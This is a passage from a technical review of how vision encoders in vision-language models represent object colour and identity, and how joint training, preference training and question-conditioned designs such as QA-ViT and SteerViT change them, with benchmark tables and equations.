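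In one variation, Liu and colleagues came close to testing what an image encoder can learn from a language model. CLIP's text encoder normally starts with random weights and trains alongside the image encoder. They replaced it with a frozen copy of Vicuna-7B, a pretrained language model. Although Vicuna had much more general knowledge, the vision-language model built on the resulting image encoder averaged 40.5 per cent, against 41.4 with the ordinary text encoder. They did not test for particular facts, so the image encoder may have gained some knowledge that did not improve the average.

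The advantage of captions may also shrink as encoders grow. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compared training with and without captions on the same large collection of web images, using encoders of up to 7 billion parameters. Image-only encoders gained more from added size and data, and matched CLIP on a wide range of questions about pictures. These comparisons suggest that captions help an encoder read text and distinguish kinds of object that have different names, such as two models of car, but nobody has shown that they help it learn the usual colours of things.

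### How much of the result could be texture

The grey pictures still show texture and material, which often go with a particular colour. Leaves have veins and are mostly green, and wood has grain and is mostly brown. *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization* (2016) describes a network that adds plausible colours to grey photographs using both low-level patterns and the content of the scene. A colour probe might succeed on an unfamiliar plant because the plant looks leafy, even if the encoder represents nothing specific to that plant.

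The check with recoloured objects does not rule out texture as a cue, since a blue strawberry has the same seeds and surface as a red one. Chen and colleagues accept this but do not regard it as a flaw. They claim that usual colour can be read through the encoder's representation of the object, and texture is part of how an encoder recognises objects.

They offer two kinds of evidence for a link with object identity. Across the layers of each encoder, colour accuracy and object accuracy tended to rise together. They also compared the colour probe's answer with the usual colour of whatever the object probe had identified, even when this was the wrong object. If the object probe misidentified a lemon as a lime, for example, "green" would count as agreement. In the later layers of every encoder except ViT-MAE, the two probes agreed for about 55 to 65 per cent of objects, more often than the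 colour probe's answer matched the true object's usual colour.

This pattern fits an encoder that links colours to kinds of object. But two probes that both relied on texture would also tend to agree, because objects that a probe confuses usually look alike, and objects that look alike often have the same colour.

ViT-MAE's results give some reason to take texture seriously as an explanation for the colour scores. Its training task, filling in missing patches, rewards attention to local detail, and it was clearly the weakest of the five encoders at recognising objects. It also trailed DINOv2 by nearly nine points on Oneata and colleagues' wider set of properties. Yet on usual colour it came within four points of the best encoder. If the colour test depended mainly on recognising the object, ViT-MAE should have fallen further behind.

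Chen and colleagues did not include an untrained encoder as a baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 14 and about 42 per cent requires learning. An untrained encoder's vectors contain some information about shape and texture but nothing learned from photographs, and Oneata and colleagues' untrained SigLIP scored above guessing. Separate results for the Pokémon would also help, because the texture of a cartoon character gives little information about its colour.

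### The same encoders after joint training

Chen and colleagues then compared three encoders before and after they were trained as parts of vision-language models. The encoders in Molmo and mPLUG-Owl started from versions of CLIP, and the one in PaliGemma started from SigLIP. The last column gives the best result from probes on the image tokens inside the language model. All figures are percentages on grey pictures, and the changes are computed from unrounded scores.

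| Model | Property | Original encoder | After joint training | Change | Inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | Colour | 43.9 | 36.8 | −7.1 | 42.7 |
| Molmo | Object | 65.0 | 26.2 | −38.8 | 59.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Colour | 43.0 | 30.8 | −12.3 | 40.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Object | 64.4 | 7.0 | −57.4 | 57.5 |
| PaliGemma | Colour | 43.3 | 42.9 | −0.4 | 43.2 |
| PaliGemma | Object | 73.3 | 71.5 | −1.9 | 69.9 |

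Joint training did not make usual colours easier to read from any of the three encoders. It made them harder to read from the two that started from CLIP, and it affected object identity in those two far more. PaliGemma's encoder hardly changed. Oneata and colleagues tested the same versions of SigLIP and PaliGemma on their 278 properties and also found almost no difference (50.1 before, 49.9 after), so this stability extends beyond colour and grey pictures.

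In mPLUG-Owl, the colour probe scored 30.8 per cent, more than twice its baseline, although the object probe identified only 7 per cent of objects. Some difference is to be expected, because choosing among ten colours is much easier than choosing among 708 objects. But the encoder's output evidently contained cues to colour that did not depend on a linear probe being able to identify the exact object. These cues may include texture or a broad category such as fruit.

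The information was still in the system. In Molmo, colour accuracy was close to its original level at the first layer of the language model, and object accuracy rose further in later layers. In mPLUG-Owl, object recognition recovered mostly at the connector, before the image tokens entered the language model. Probes scored near the majority baseline when the researchers fed in a blank image, so the recovered information depended on the picture.

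Chen and colleagues conclude that joint training probably reformatted the information instead of removing it. The case is strong for object identity in mPLUG-Owl, because the connector receives the picture only through the encoder. The connector's design also suggests a mechanism. It gathers the encoder's output into a small set of learned summary vectors (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *mPLUG-Owl*), so it can pick out a few informative patches, whereas Chen and colleagues' probe of the encoder averaged over all of them.

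The language model probably supplied little of the colour knowledge itself. If it had supplied much, colour should have been easier to read inside the language model than in the original encoder. In all three models, the best scores inside the language model were level with the original encoder's or slightly below them. The recovery also appeared at Molmo's first layer, where the language model had had little opportunity to add its own knowledge.

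Molmo's design suggests two further explanations for its recovery. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) report in *Molmo and PixMo* that the model's connector reads the encoder's third-to-last and tenth-to-last layers together. If joint training divided information between these layers, probing one layer at a time would underestimate what the connector receives. Molmo also normally processes enlarged sections of a picture alongside the whole. If Chen and colleagues kept this setting, the image tokens contained detail that was missing when they probed the encoder by itself.

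### Why the three models are hard to compare

The training of mPLUG-Owl and Molmo differed in many ways besides the choice of language model, so the language models may not explain the different outcomes. Ye and colleagues trained mPLUG-Owl's encoder on captioned web images while keeping the language model frozen, so only the encoder and connector could adapt. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0001. Deitke and colleagues first trained all of Molmo's parts together on long, detailed captions of 712,000 images, and the encoder's learning rate in this stage was about a seventeenth of mPLUG-Owl's.

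PaliGemma's encoder was also updated during training, and the main training stage used a billion examples. *PaliGemma* (2024) explains that its developers raised the encoder's learning rate slowly from the start, so that poor early signals from a language model not yet trained on images would not damage the encoder. This precaution could explain why the encoder stayed so close to the original SigLIP, but so could the properties of SigLIP itself or the choice of training tasks.

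SigLIP encoders do change under other training schedules. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) examined LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers also trained a SigLIP encoder jointly with a language model. The original SigLIP did better than the jointly trained encoder on all six of the paper's probing tasks. The image tokens inside the language model made up for the loss on three tasks, but still did worse than the original encoder on the other three, which required separating objects or regions from their surroundings. The language model therefore may not recover what the encoder loses, at least for information about where things are.

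Small differences can also arise without any change to the encoder. Oneata and colleagues report 48.4 points for CLIP and 45.0 for the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, although LLaVA-1.5's developers kept their CLIP encoder frozen. The gap must come from something else, such as LLaVA-1.5's larger images or where the researchers took the vectors from. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by matching image resolution within each pair. Molmo's loss of 7.1 points on colour is still small enough to treat with caution, but the losses on object recognition are far too large to dismiss this way.

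The results therefore provide no evidence that a language model's knowledge of colours improved any of these encoders. They cannot rule out the opposite effect, in which the language model's knowledge made it less necessary for the encoder to represent colour.

### What the models answered

Chen and colleagues asked the three complete models for the visible colour of the object in each grey picture. Molmo answered "gray" for 23.4 per cent of the kinds of object, PaliGemma for 17.3 and mPLUG-Owl for 14.9. All three were better at naming the object, with 53 to 61 per cent correct.

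These scores are poor, but the question is slightly ambiguous. Someone looking at a black-and-white photograph of a banana might reasonably say that the banana is yellow. Chen and colleagues do not report which colours the models gave instead.

When the researchers asked for the object's typical real-world colour, Molmo was right for 44.5 per cent of the kinds of object, mPLUG-Owl for 25.6 per cent and PaliGemma for 4.1 per cent. PaliGemma would have done better by always answering "white". Yet a linear probe on its image tokens recovered the usual colour for 43.2 per cent, so its low score was due more to how the model handled the question than to what its image tokens contained.

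The failure to name the visible grey probably also arises after the encoder. Colour probes on CLIP and SigLIP gained 35 to 40 points when the pictures had colour, so these encoders produce clearly different vectors for grey and coloured versions of the same objects. A probe trained to tell the two versions apart in the jointly trained encoders would show whether the language models received the information needed to answer "gray".

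## How training with a language model changes the encoder

Molmo, mPLUG-Owl and PaliGemma differ in too many ways to show what the language model contributed to the changes in their encoders. Other studies vary the language model or the training method and keep nearly everything else fixed. Their results are easier to interpret if we know how the correction that reaches the encoder depends on the language model.

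### How the correction depends on the language model

During joint training, the correction passes back through the language model and the connector to the encoder's weights φ. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, "yellow" and "grey", and the language model scores the right answer against the wrong one with a simple weighted sum:

s = w · z + b

Here z is an image token, w contains the weights with which the language model reads colour from that token, and b is how strongly it expects the answer once it has recognised the object. The probability of the right answer is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and the loss L is −log p. The chain rule then gives

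∂L/∂φ = −(1 − p) · w · ∂z/∂V · ∂V/∂φ

The language model affects this product through its weights w and its expectation b. The weights determine which change to the image token would be an improvement. The expectation affects p, and therefore the size of the correction, 1 − p.

Suppose the encoder does not yet represent the colour of bananas. In this invented example, a language model trained on text about bananas gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95, and an uninformed model gives it 0.5. With the informed model, the size factor is 0.05 for a picture of a yellow banana and 0.95 for a grey one, while with the uninformed model it is 0.5 for both. A grey banana therefore produces a correction 19 times as large as a yellow one does with the informed model. But if only one banana in a hundred is grey, the informed model's average size factor is about 0.06, roughly an eighth of the uninformed model's,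 so the total correction is much smaller.

In a real language model, w varies with the picture and the question, and a more capable model may also have a better w. The arithmetic shows only that knowledge can weaken the training signal as well as improve it.

Freezing the encoder blocks this route. The correction still reaches the connector, which can learn to emphasise different parts of the encoder's output, but V(I) stays the same for every image. Developers differ on whether to freeze the encoder. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) states that vision-language models often keep their encoders frozen throughout training, and gives Google's Gemma 4 as a recent example. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, describe joint updating as the norm. Song and colleagues surveyed seven public codebases for reinforcement learning on vision-language models and found that four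 update the encoder and three freeze it.

### Encoders trained with small and large language models

The most detailed study of this route is *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, which Song and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They varied the size of the language model and used SigLIP2 encoders of four sizes, from 86 million to 1 billion parameters. They first trained the connector alone on 558,000 captioned images, then trained the whole system on 3.2 million examples.

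In the last stage, Song and colleagues compared two methods on the same 20,000 images and questions. Supervised fine-tuning used a good answer to each question, while DPO, a form of preference training, also used a worse answer. Song and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, hence the paper's title. With 256 examples per update, one pass through this data takes only about 80 updates.

The 4.4-point difference on ImageNet between the largest and smallest language models, mentioned earlier, comes from a 400-million-parameter encoder after DPO. On the same test, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 1.8 points for that encoder with the 3-billion-parameter language model, and by 2.0 points for a smaller encoder with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

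The figure of 4.4 points describes the encoder and connector together, because the probe read the connector's output. That output must be as long as the language model's vectors, which have 896 numbers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter one. A probe given four times as many numbers may do better even if the encoders are equally good. Song and colleagues repeated the test on the encoder's own output, which always has the same length, and again found higher scores with larger language models. So the encoder itself did change, but 4.4 points may overstate the change.

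### Why preference training might work better

DPO works on pairs of answers, a chosen one y_c and a rejected one y_r. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c) − log π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a fixed copy made before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

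In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a window has curtains. Both answers begin by confirming that it does, but the chosen answer then describes a floral pattern, while the rejected one calls the curtains white. Supervised fine-tuning uses every word of the chosen answer, including the opening, which the model may get right without much help from the picture. In DPO, the identical opening contributes equally to the terms for the chosen and rejected answers, so it cancels out. The training signal comes from where the answers differ, which in this case depends on how the fabric looks.

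This fits what Song and colleagues found when they measured how strongly the loss depended on each patch of the encoder's output. Under both methods, large gradients occurred mainly in regions relevant to the question, but DPO's were more concentrated there. For general requests, such as describing the whole image, both methods spread their gradients across the image. The prompt cannot affect a standard encoder during use, but during training it helps determine which parts of the image contribute most to the encoder's updates.

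Better targeting should also help the encoder represent where things are. To test this, the researchers trained a small network on the frozen patch vectors to label each patch by category. DPO gave better results than supervised fine-tuning for all six encoders, though the gains were small (1.1 points for one version of CLIP). More training examples improved the complete models' answers under both methods, but the encoder's ImageNet score rose only under DPO. With supervised fine-tuning, the extra learning seems to have happened mostly in the connector and language model.

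DPO may also have an advantage because it disturbs the encoder less. Song and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for DPO, because each method works best at a different rate. If fine-tuning tends to damage an encoder's existing categories, larger steps could damage them more. When the researchers replaced 80 per cent of the examples with longer or differently formatted ones, supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's average score from 62.2 to 53.2, while the score with DPO stayed stable. This result is for the whole model, but it shows that supervised fine-tuning can be destructive in this setting.

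A replication with GRPO makes the learning rate a less likely explanation. GRPO has the model write several answers to a question, scores them with a rule, and makes the better ones more likely. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with GRPO or with supervised fine-tuning, keeping the other settings the same. A probe on the encoder alone scored 53.9 per cent on ImageNet after GRPO and 52.0 after supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO was also 1.8 points better at labelling patches. GRPO's advantage is about as large as DPO's. It could still come from less forgetting, since GRPO trains the model on its own answers, which need not change its behaviour much.

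### Whether the encoder improved or lost less

The ImageNet results above compare trained encoders only with each other. The larger language model might have improved its encoder more than the smaller one did, or both might have made their encoders worse, with the larger model causing a smaller loss. Chen and colleagues found such losses in Molmo and mPLUG-Owl. To distinguish these possibilities, we need the encoder's score before joint training.

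Song and colleagues make this comparison in a different test, building new vision-language models on the encoders. They took each trained encoder from its original system, froze it, connected it to a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained the new system's connector and language model on another dataset. The new model averaged 52.4 points across 16 benchmarks with the untouched 400-million-parameter SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6 with the encoder from supervised fine-tuning, and 55.6 with the one from DPO. By this measure, joint training improved the encoder, and supervised fine-tuning alone produced about two thirds of the gain.

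The researchers call the DPO procedure PIVOT and propose it as an extra training stage for any encoder. It took 18 hours on eight H100 processors, which they say is less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for an encoder's original training. The table gives scores for new vision-language models built on six of the encoders, with and without PIVOT. The last two columns cover only benchmarks that require reading text or charts.

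| Encoder | Average before | Average after | Text and charts before | Text and charts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9 | 56.7 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million | 52.4 | 55.6 | 46.6 | 53.9 |
| SigLIP, 400 million | 50.9 | 53.2 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| CLIP, 303 million | 46.3 | 49.5 | 35.1 | 37.8 |
| DINOv2, 1 billion | 40.9 | 43.6 | 17.6 | 18.7 |
| MAE, 632 million | 36.8 | 39.7 | 17.3 | 18.2 |

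After PIVOT, the SigLIP2 encoder with 400 million parameters did better than the one-billion-parameter version without PIVOT. More than half of its gain came from the benchmarks with text and charts. DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images alone, improved by a similar amount overall but hardly at all on reading. Even after PIVOT, DINOv2 scored lower than CLIP without it. Training on three million examples with a language model seems to have refined what these encoders already represented, but it did not make up for the lack of training on captions.

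The encoder may not account for the whole gain, because the scores after PIVOT include part of a trained connector. Song and colleagues tried keeping none, one or both layers of the old connector in the new model, and they kept the first layer for their main results because that worked best. For the trained encoder with an entirely new connector, their comparison lists an average of 52.4 and four category scores identical to those of the untouched encoder. This row most likely shows the untouched encoder under the wrong label. If the label is correct, the connector layer accounts for the entire gain.

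A second study supports the view that the encoder itself can improve. In *VersaViT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the encoder from Qwen2-VL and trained it further on captions and questions, together with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. They then froze the encoder and trained a connector between it and a different, much larger language model, Qwen3-8B. The average on eight benchmarks rose from 64.8 to 66.1, so the encoder had not merely adapted to the language model it was trained with.

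### Knowledge or a clearer signal

Song and colleagues' explanation, that larger language models send more informative training signals back to the encoder, could mean two things. A language model that can tell a whippet from a greyhound in text may push its encoder to represent the difference. But a larger model may also make fewer mistakes with language. Its wrong answers would then be more likely to come from how the image was encoded, and the corrections sent to the encoder would be less noisy.

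Encoders trained with larger language models also matched other language models more closely in which things they represent as similar. The comparison used encoders trained with three sizes of Qwen2.5 and five language models from other families, including Gemma and LLaMA. Encoders trained with DPO matched more closely than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Since the reference models were not Qwen models, the encoders had not just copied the peculiarities of one language model.

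This result comes closest to showing a transfer of conceptual knowledge, because it concerns how the encoder organises images rather than how well it scores. But Song and colleagues point out that stronger vision models tend to match language models more closely anyway. A clearer training signal could have improved the match by making the encoder better at recognising objects, without any knowledge passing from the language model. The test also used only 1,024 examples, and the researchers averaged over three training runs to reduce variation.

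Breaking down the ImageNet gain by category would give better evidence. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model presumably knows little about the rarer ones. If knowledge caused the gain, the 7-billion-parameter model's advantage should be largest for categories that the smallest model cannot describe. The advantage should be about the same for rare breeds as for common categories such as bananas if the signal was only less noisy. It would also help to compare a language model with an earlier checkpoint of itself, which has the same size and vector length, although the later checkpoint has better language skills as well as more knowledge.

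ImageNet accuracy is weak evidence about the other possibility, that the language model's knowledge makes an encoder less sensitive. In the banana calculation, the language model could predict the colour because it had already recognised the object. It usually cannot predict which object a photograph shows, so even a very knowledgeable model needs the encoder for that. Training with a larger language model might therefore improve the encoder's recognition of bananas but do little to make it represent whether a particular banana is yellow or grey. Song and colleagues' results are compatible with this possibility.

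### What question answering does not teach

An encoder trained on answers can also fail to capture information that answers seldom require. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to test the frozen encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on estimating how far away each point in a scene is and assigning each pixel to a category. Qwen2-VL's encoder scored 33.6 on a standard test of pixel labelling, compared with 42.7 for the largest SigLIP2 encoder and 55.9 for a version of DINOv3 with 7 billion parameters. These encoders differ in size and origin, so the gaps don't show that joint training caused the weakness.

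The further training of Qwen2-VL's encoder is a more direct test because it compares the same encoder before and after. Training on captions and questions raised the average question-answering score by 1.3 points, but the pixel-labelling score fell from 33.6 to 32.0 and the error on distances rose from 0.541 to 0.557. These losses are small, and the comparison does not measure what the encoder had already lost or gained in its original training with Qwen2-VL's language model.

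With more data, part of the loss disappeared. When Liu and colleagues trained on 35 million examples of captions and questions, pixel labelling reached 34.7, slightly above where it had started, though the error on distances was still a little larger than at first (0.547). Training on question answering did little to improve the encoder's spatial information, but these results don't establish that it erodes that information, since a linear probe may miss what training has only rearranged.

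The chain rule suggests that if changing an object's estimated distance would not affect the answer, the loss does not depend on that estimate and the encoder receives no correction to it. For example, a model can correctly say what a worker is doing even if its encoder only roughly represents how far the worker is from an excavator.

Liu and colleagues then added training tasks that did depend on such details. They attached one small network to the encoder to predict distances and another to outline objects described by a phrase. With both additions, the distance error fell to 0.473 and the pixel-labelling score rose to 49.6, while the question-answering score stayed at 66.4. The encoder could therefore handle both kinds of task, and its earlier weakness came more from what it was trained on than from a lack of capacity. The distances used for training came from another model, Depth Anything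 V2, and models also produced many of the outlines and descriptions.

These results, like those for Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, show that an encoder's usefulness to a language model and its linear probe scores can change in opposite directions. Lower probe accuracy after joint training is therefore weak evidence that the complete system extracts less information from images, and higher question-answering scores are weak evidence that the encoder represents the scene more fully.

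### Frozen against trained encoders

Song and colleagues also compared freezing the encoder with training it. With the original SigLIP2 encoder and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the complete model averaged 52.4 points when the encoder was frozen and 54.5 when it was trained. Scores rose by 4.5 points on benchmarks with text and charts, and by 0.8 on those that depend on scientific or mathematical knowledge. Training the encoder thus mainly helped the system extract more information from the image.

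When the new system could update its encoder, starting from the PIVOT version instead of the original raised the average by only 0.7 points, to 55.2. Ordinary joint training therefore provides most of PIVOT's benefit, so PIVOT is most useful to developers who want to keep the encoder frozen afterwards.

*EmbeddingGemma 2* presents an embedding model, which converts each text, image, video or sound input into a single vector so that a search system can compare them. The model starts from the weights of a Gemma 4 language model and a Gemma 4 image encoder. Schechter Vera and colleagues describe earlier comparisons of freezing and training the encoder in vision-language models as mixed. In an intermediate version of their own model, training the encoder along with the rest gave an average score of 52.3 on a large set of image, video and document tasks, against 48.2 with the encoder frozen. Both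 runs started from a checkpoint trained only on text, so the encoder had not already adapted to the system.

The training signal in this comparison did not come from answer words. The researchers used distillation, in which the model learns to produce the same vectors as a larger model, here Gemini Embedding 2. The loss was the squared distance between the two models' vectors:

L = ‖u − ũ‖²

where u is the vector from the model in training and ũ the one from the larger model. The correction still passes back through weights that began as a language model's, but knowledge can also enter through the target. If Gemini Embedding 2 places a photograph of an excavator beside a worker close to texts about accidents, the smaller model has to do the same, and its encoder may change to make that easier. The experiment does not separate this influence from the effect of simply having more weights to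 adjust.

Training the encoder added 5.8 points on image tasks, 4.0 on video and only 1.7 on visual documents, whereas Song and colleagues found the largest improvement on text and charts. The gain on documents may have been small partly because the model used too few image tokens for them. In a separate test, raising the limit from 280 to 560 tokens per image in another intermediate version of the model increased the document score from 63.4 to 67.6 and left the image score almost unchanged. For small print, the number of image tokens that reached the language-derived part of the model seems to have limited performance more than the encoder's weights did.

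## Encoders that receive text while they look

Even after joint training, a standard encoder produces the same output, V(I), for an image whatever the question. In some designs the encoder also receives the question Q, so its output, V(I|Q), can change with the prompt. That change might come from conceptual knowledge, or the text might only tell the encoder what to look for. The prompt "Find the cable" requires much less knowledge than "What could injure the worker?"

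### Joint models and the 2021 ablation study

Around 2019, several groups extended BERT to process a caption and an image together. VisualBERT and UNITER passed words and image regions through a single transformer, while ViLBERT and LXMERT used two streams that exchanged information. In all four models, words could alter the vectors for image regions.

In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) tested whether five models that receive text while processing an image use that text. They used 1,000 captioned photographs in which people had marked which phrase refers to which object. They hid the words of a phrase and measured how well each model predicted them with and without the picture. They also hid an image region and measured how well each model predicted its category with and without the caption. Removing the picture made word prediction up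 to 25 per cent worse. Removing the caption made category prediction only 1 to 10 per cent worse, and removing just the phrase that named the object made it 0.5 to 3 per cent worse.

This is surprising, because the caption often named the hidden object. Frank and colleagues tried random starting weights instead of BERT's, training on images first, and hiding more of the overlapping regions, but the models still made little use of the text. They suspect the training labels, which came from an object detector whose top prediction matched the human label in only 38 per cent of the cases they could check. If the detector mislabels a girl, a caption containing "girl" does little to help the model predict that label. Most of the models also did not use the caption when tested on correct labels, presumably because they had not learned to use it during training.

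A connection from text to image vectors therefore has little effect unless training rewards its use. These models also received their region vectors from the detector, which had no access to the caption, so the text could not affect how the pixels were first processed.

### Question Aware ViT

Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues (2024), in *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning*, proposed that ordinary vision-language models encode the image given the question, V(I|Q), instead of the image alone, V(I). Their method, QA-ViT, turns the question into a set of vectors. Each affected layer of the encoder then has a small network that converts these vectors to the same length as the image vectors.

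In a normal self-attention layer, the M image vectors take information only from one another. QA-ViT appends the question's vectors F_Q to the image vectors F_V, so that the image positions can read the question too, and then keeps only the outputs at the M image positions:

F′ = Attention([F_V ; F_Q]), first M positions

F_VQ = P(F′) + tanh(β) · P_g(F′)

Here P is the layer's original output projection and P_g is a new one. The number β starts at 0, so the new projection contributes nothing at first, and its contribution grows gradually during training. The encoder's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts the added parts, the connector, and a small set of extra weights in the language model.

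With a CLIP encoder and the language model Flan-T5-large, QA-ViT raised accuracy from 70.0 to 72.0 per cent on general questions about photographs (the benchmark VQAv2) and from 44.7 to 48.7 per cent on questions about text in photographs (TextVQA). To test whether the added weights helped regardless of the text the encoder received, Ganz and colleagues also trained a version that always got the same prompt. It scored 70.1 per cent on VQAv2 and 45.8 per cent on TextVQA, so most of the gain depended on the actual question.

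These results come from adding the question to the encoder's top layers. Adding it to the bottom layers instead reduced the scores to 67.9 and 41.7, below those of the model without text in its encoder. The researchers say this is because early layers extract basic visual detail and should not be modified.

QA-ViT helped less as the language model grew. Across three sizes of Flan-T5, the gain on VQAv2 fell from 5.2 points to 0.8, and the gain on TextVQA fell from 4.8 to 2.3. Ganz and colleagues argue that a larger language model can make better use of what the encoder provides but cannot recover what the encoder left out, such as small print. In LLaVA-1.5, the gains were 0.8 points on VQAv2 and 1.7 on TextVQA. In *CoVFT*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt QA-ViT in LLaVA-1.5 and found an even smaller effect, with an average of 59.1 on twelve benchmarks against 58.9 for an ordinary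 frozen encoder.

### SteerViT

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, add text to encoders that are already trained, mainly DINOv2. In their system, SteerViT, a separate text encoder called RoBERTa turns a phrase into vectors H. In every other block of the image encoder, a new cross-attention layer lets the patch vectors X read the phrase:

X̂ = softmax( (X W₁)(H W₂)ᵀ / √d ) · H W₃

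X_new = X + tanh(α) · X̂

The first line compares every patch with every word and gives each patch a mixture of the word vectors, weighted by how well each word matches the patch. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The second line adds this mixture to the patch. Because α starts at 0, the system begins as an exact copy of DINOv2.

Both original encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only about 21 million added parameters. The training task is to mark the patches that show what a phrase refers to, using 2.28 million pairs of images and phrases. The loss is

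L = −Σ_i y_i log p_i

where y_i is the share of patch i that the object covers and p_i is the model's prediction for that patch. The model can do well only by using the phrase, which gives it the incentive that the early joint models lacked.

For their main test, Ruthardt and colleagues edited small objects into photographs of six kinds of scene. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, for example, the system had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among kitchens with other added objects. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. DINOv2, which received no text, was right 43.7 per cent of the time, because its summary of the image mostly reflected the whole scene. SteerViT was right 96.0 per cent of the time when it received a description of the object. With a description of the wrong object, it was right 47.7 per cent of the time, close to DINOv2's score.

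In an ablation that moved the text to after DINOv2's last layer, the score was still 93.3. DINOv2's output without text must therefore have already contained most of the information needed to find the fruit bowl. Early text helped MAE much more, raising its score from 41.0 with text after the last layer to 74.9 with text inside the encoder.

Adding text inside the encoder also helped DINOv2 recognise one particular mug among many. On a score that combines precision and recall, SteerViT reached 58.1 with text inside the encoder and 36.6 with text after it, while DINOv2 without text scored 29.6. But another vision-language model had written the prompts for this test, which described each object's appearance in detail. With only the word "mug" as the prompt, SteerViT scored 27.9, slightly below DINOv2 without text. The improvement came from the prompts' details about the particular object.

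### Other ways to bring in the question

*FocalLens* (Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) turns an instruction into a single vector and feeds it to CLIP's image encoder as an extra token alongside the patches. It fine-tunes the encoder on about 150,000 examples from visual instruction data, each with an image, an instruction and an answer. The training is contrastive, as in CLIP, but matches the image embedding V(I|Q) to the right answer instead of a caption. The same image appears with several instructions, so the encoder has to take the instruction into account.

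The effect was clearest on simple pictures of coloured shapes. CLIP scored 57.1 and FocalLens 87.3 at finding pictures of the same colour, while at matching shapes they scored 90.2 and 93.5. FocalLens also had training that CLIP lacked, so this comparison isolates the effect of the instruction less well than a fixed-prompt control would.

CoVFT addresses a problem with joint training. Zhou and colleagues trained two vision-language models on the same images, one to locate objects and the other to write captions, and found that the weights of their encoders drifted steadily apart. An encoder that has to learn both tasks receives conflicting corrections. CoVFT therefore puts four copies, or "experts", of the feed-forward network into each layer in the second half of the encoder. (The feed-forward network is the part of a layer that processes each vector separately.) A context vector c, computed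 from the question and the picture, determines how much each expert E_n contributes:

z_new = Σ_n g_n(c) · E_n(z)

The weights g_n(c) add up to 1. Training adjusts the experts, the network that computes c, the encoder's normalisation layers, the connector and the language model. In LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the average on the twelve benchmarks was 61.1, compared with 58.9 for a frozen encoder and 59.3 for one trained in the ordinary way. The average was 59.8 when c came from the picture alone and 60.6 when c came from the question alone. Giving the experts equal weights yielded 59.6, so most of the improvement depended on weighting them according to c.

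*Query-Adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (Balaji, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses the question only after the encoder has finished. Its system, QART, takes the 729 vectors produced by a frozen SigLIP2 encoder, so V(I) is the same for every question. A trained module scores each vector's relevance to the question and keeps those that score above a threshold. QART then summarises them in a few new vectors and checks how well it can reconstruct the relevant part of the encoder's output from these. If too much is missing, it adds more vectors and tries again, up to a limit of 32.

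On the fruit-bowl test, QART scored 92.0, compared with 68.5 for SigLIP2's summary of the image. Without the selection of relevant patches, QART's score fell to 79.7. On VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5 answered 76.4 per cent of questions correctly with an average of 29 QART vectors and 81.4 per cent with all 729 SigLIP2 vectors, so selecting by question kept most of the useful information but lost some.

### Knowledge or only instructions

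An encoder can receive the language model's knowledge through text only if the text vectors contain that knowledge, so a first step is to check where each system gets these vectors.

| System | Source of the text vectors | Part of the model that answers? |
|---|---|---|
| QA-ViT with Flan-T5 | The half of Flan-T5 that reads the input | Yes |
| QA-ViT with LLaVA-1.5 | The language model's table of word vectors | Yes, but before any of its layers |
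| SteerViT | RoBERTa | No |
| FocalLens | A copy of CLIP's text encoder | No |
| CoVFT | BERT | No |
| QART | SigLIP2's text encoder | No |

Only QA-ViT with Flan-T5 gives the encoder a question that the answering model's own layers have processed. Even in this model, the language model's knowledge seems to have contributed little. When Ganz and colleagues took the text vectors from BERT instead, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on VQAv2 and 0.4 on TextVQA. Flan-T5's word vectors, without any processing by its layers, still gave half of the original gain on VQAv2 and 70 per cent of the gain on TextVQA.

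A separate text encoder can have conceptual knowledge of its own. RoBERTa learned from a large amount of text and may well link bananas with yellow. But Ruthardt and colleagues found that replacing it with a version about a third of the size lowered SteerViT's score on the fruit-bowl test by only 0.3 points. The test requires little more than knowing what the words "fruit bowl" refer to. CoVFT's context vectors mostly formed groups by type of task, such as locating or describing a region. CoVFT's average gain over the frozen encoder was 4.1 points on tasks that depend mainly on vision but only 0.7 on those that involve knowledge or reading text.

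The way SteerViT groups pictures is the best evidence for something closer to conceptual knowledge. DINOv2 grouped 500 photographs by kind of object. With the prompt "animal", SteerViT put the animals in one large group and everything else in another, while keeping dogs closer to cats than to birds. With the prompt "eye", it grouped pictures of people with the animals. Putting birds and dogs together as animals requires conceptual knowledge. However, SteerViT could have learned this from training phrases that called both animals, and the "eye" grouping may reflect the fact that eyes are often visible in the pictures. The evidence also consists of two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances between groups.

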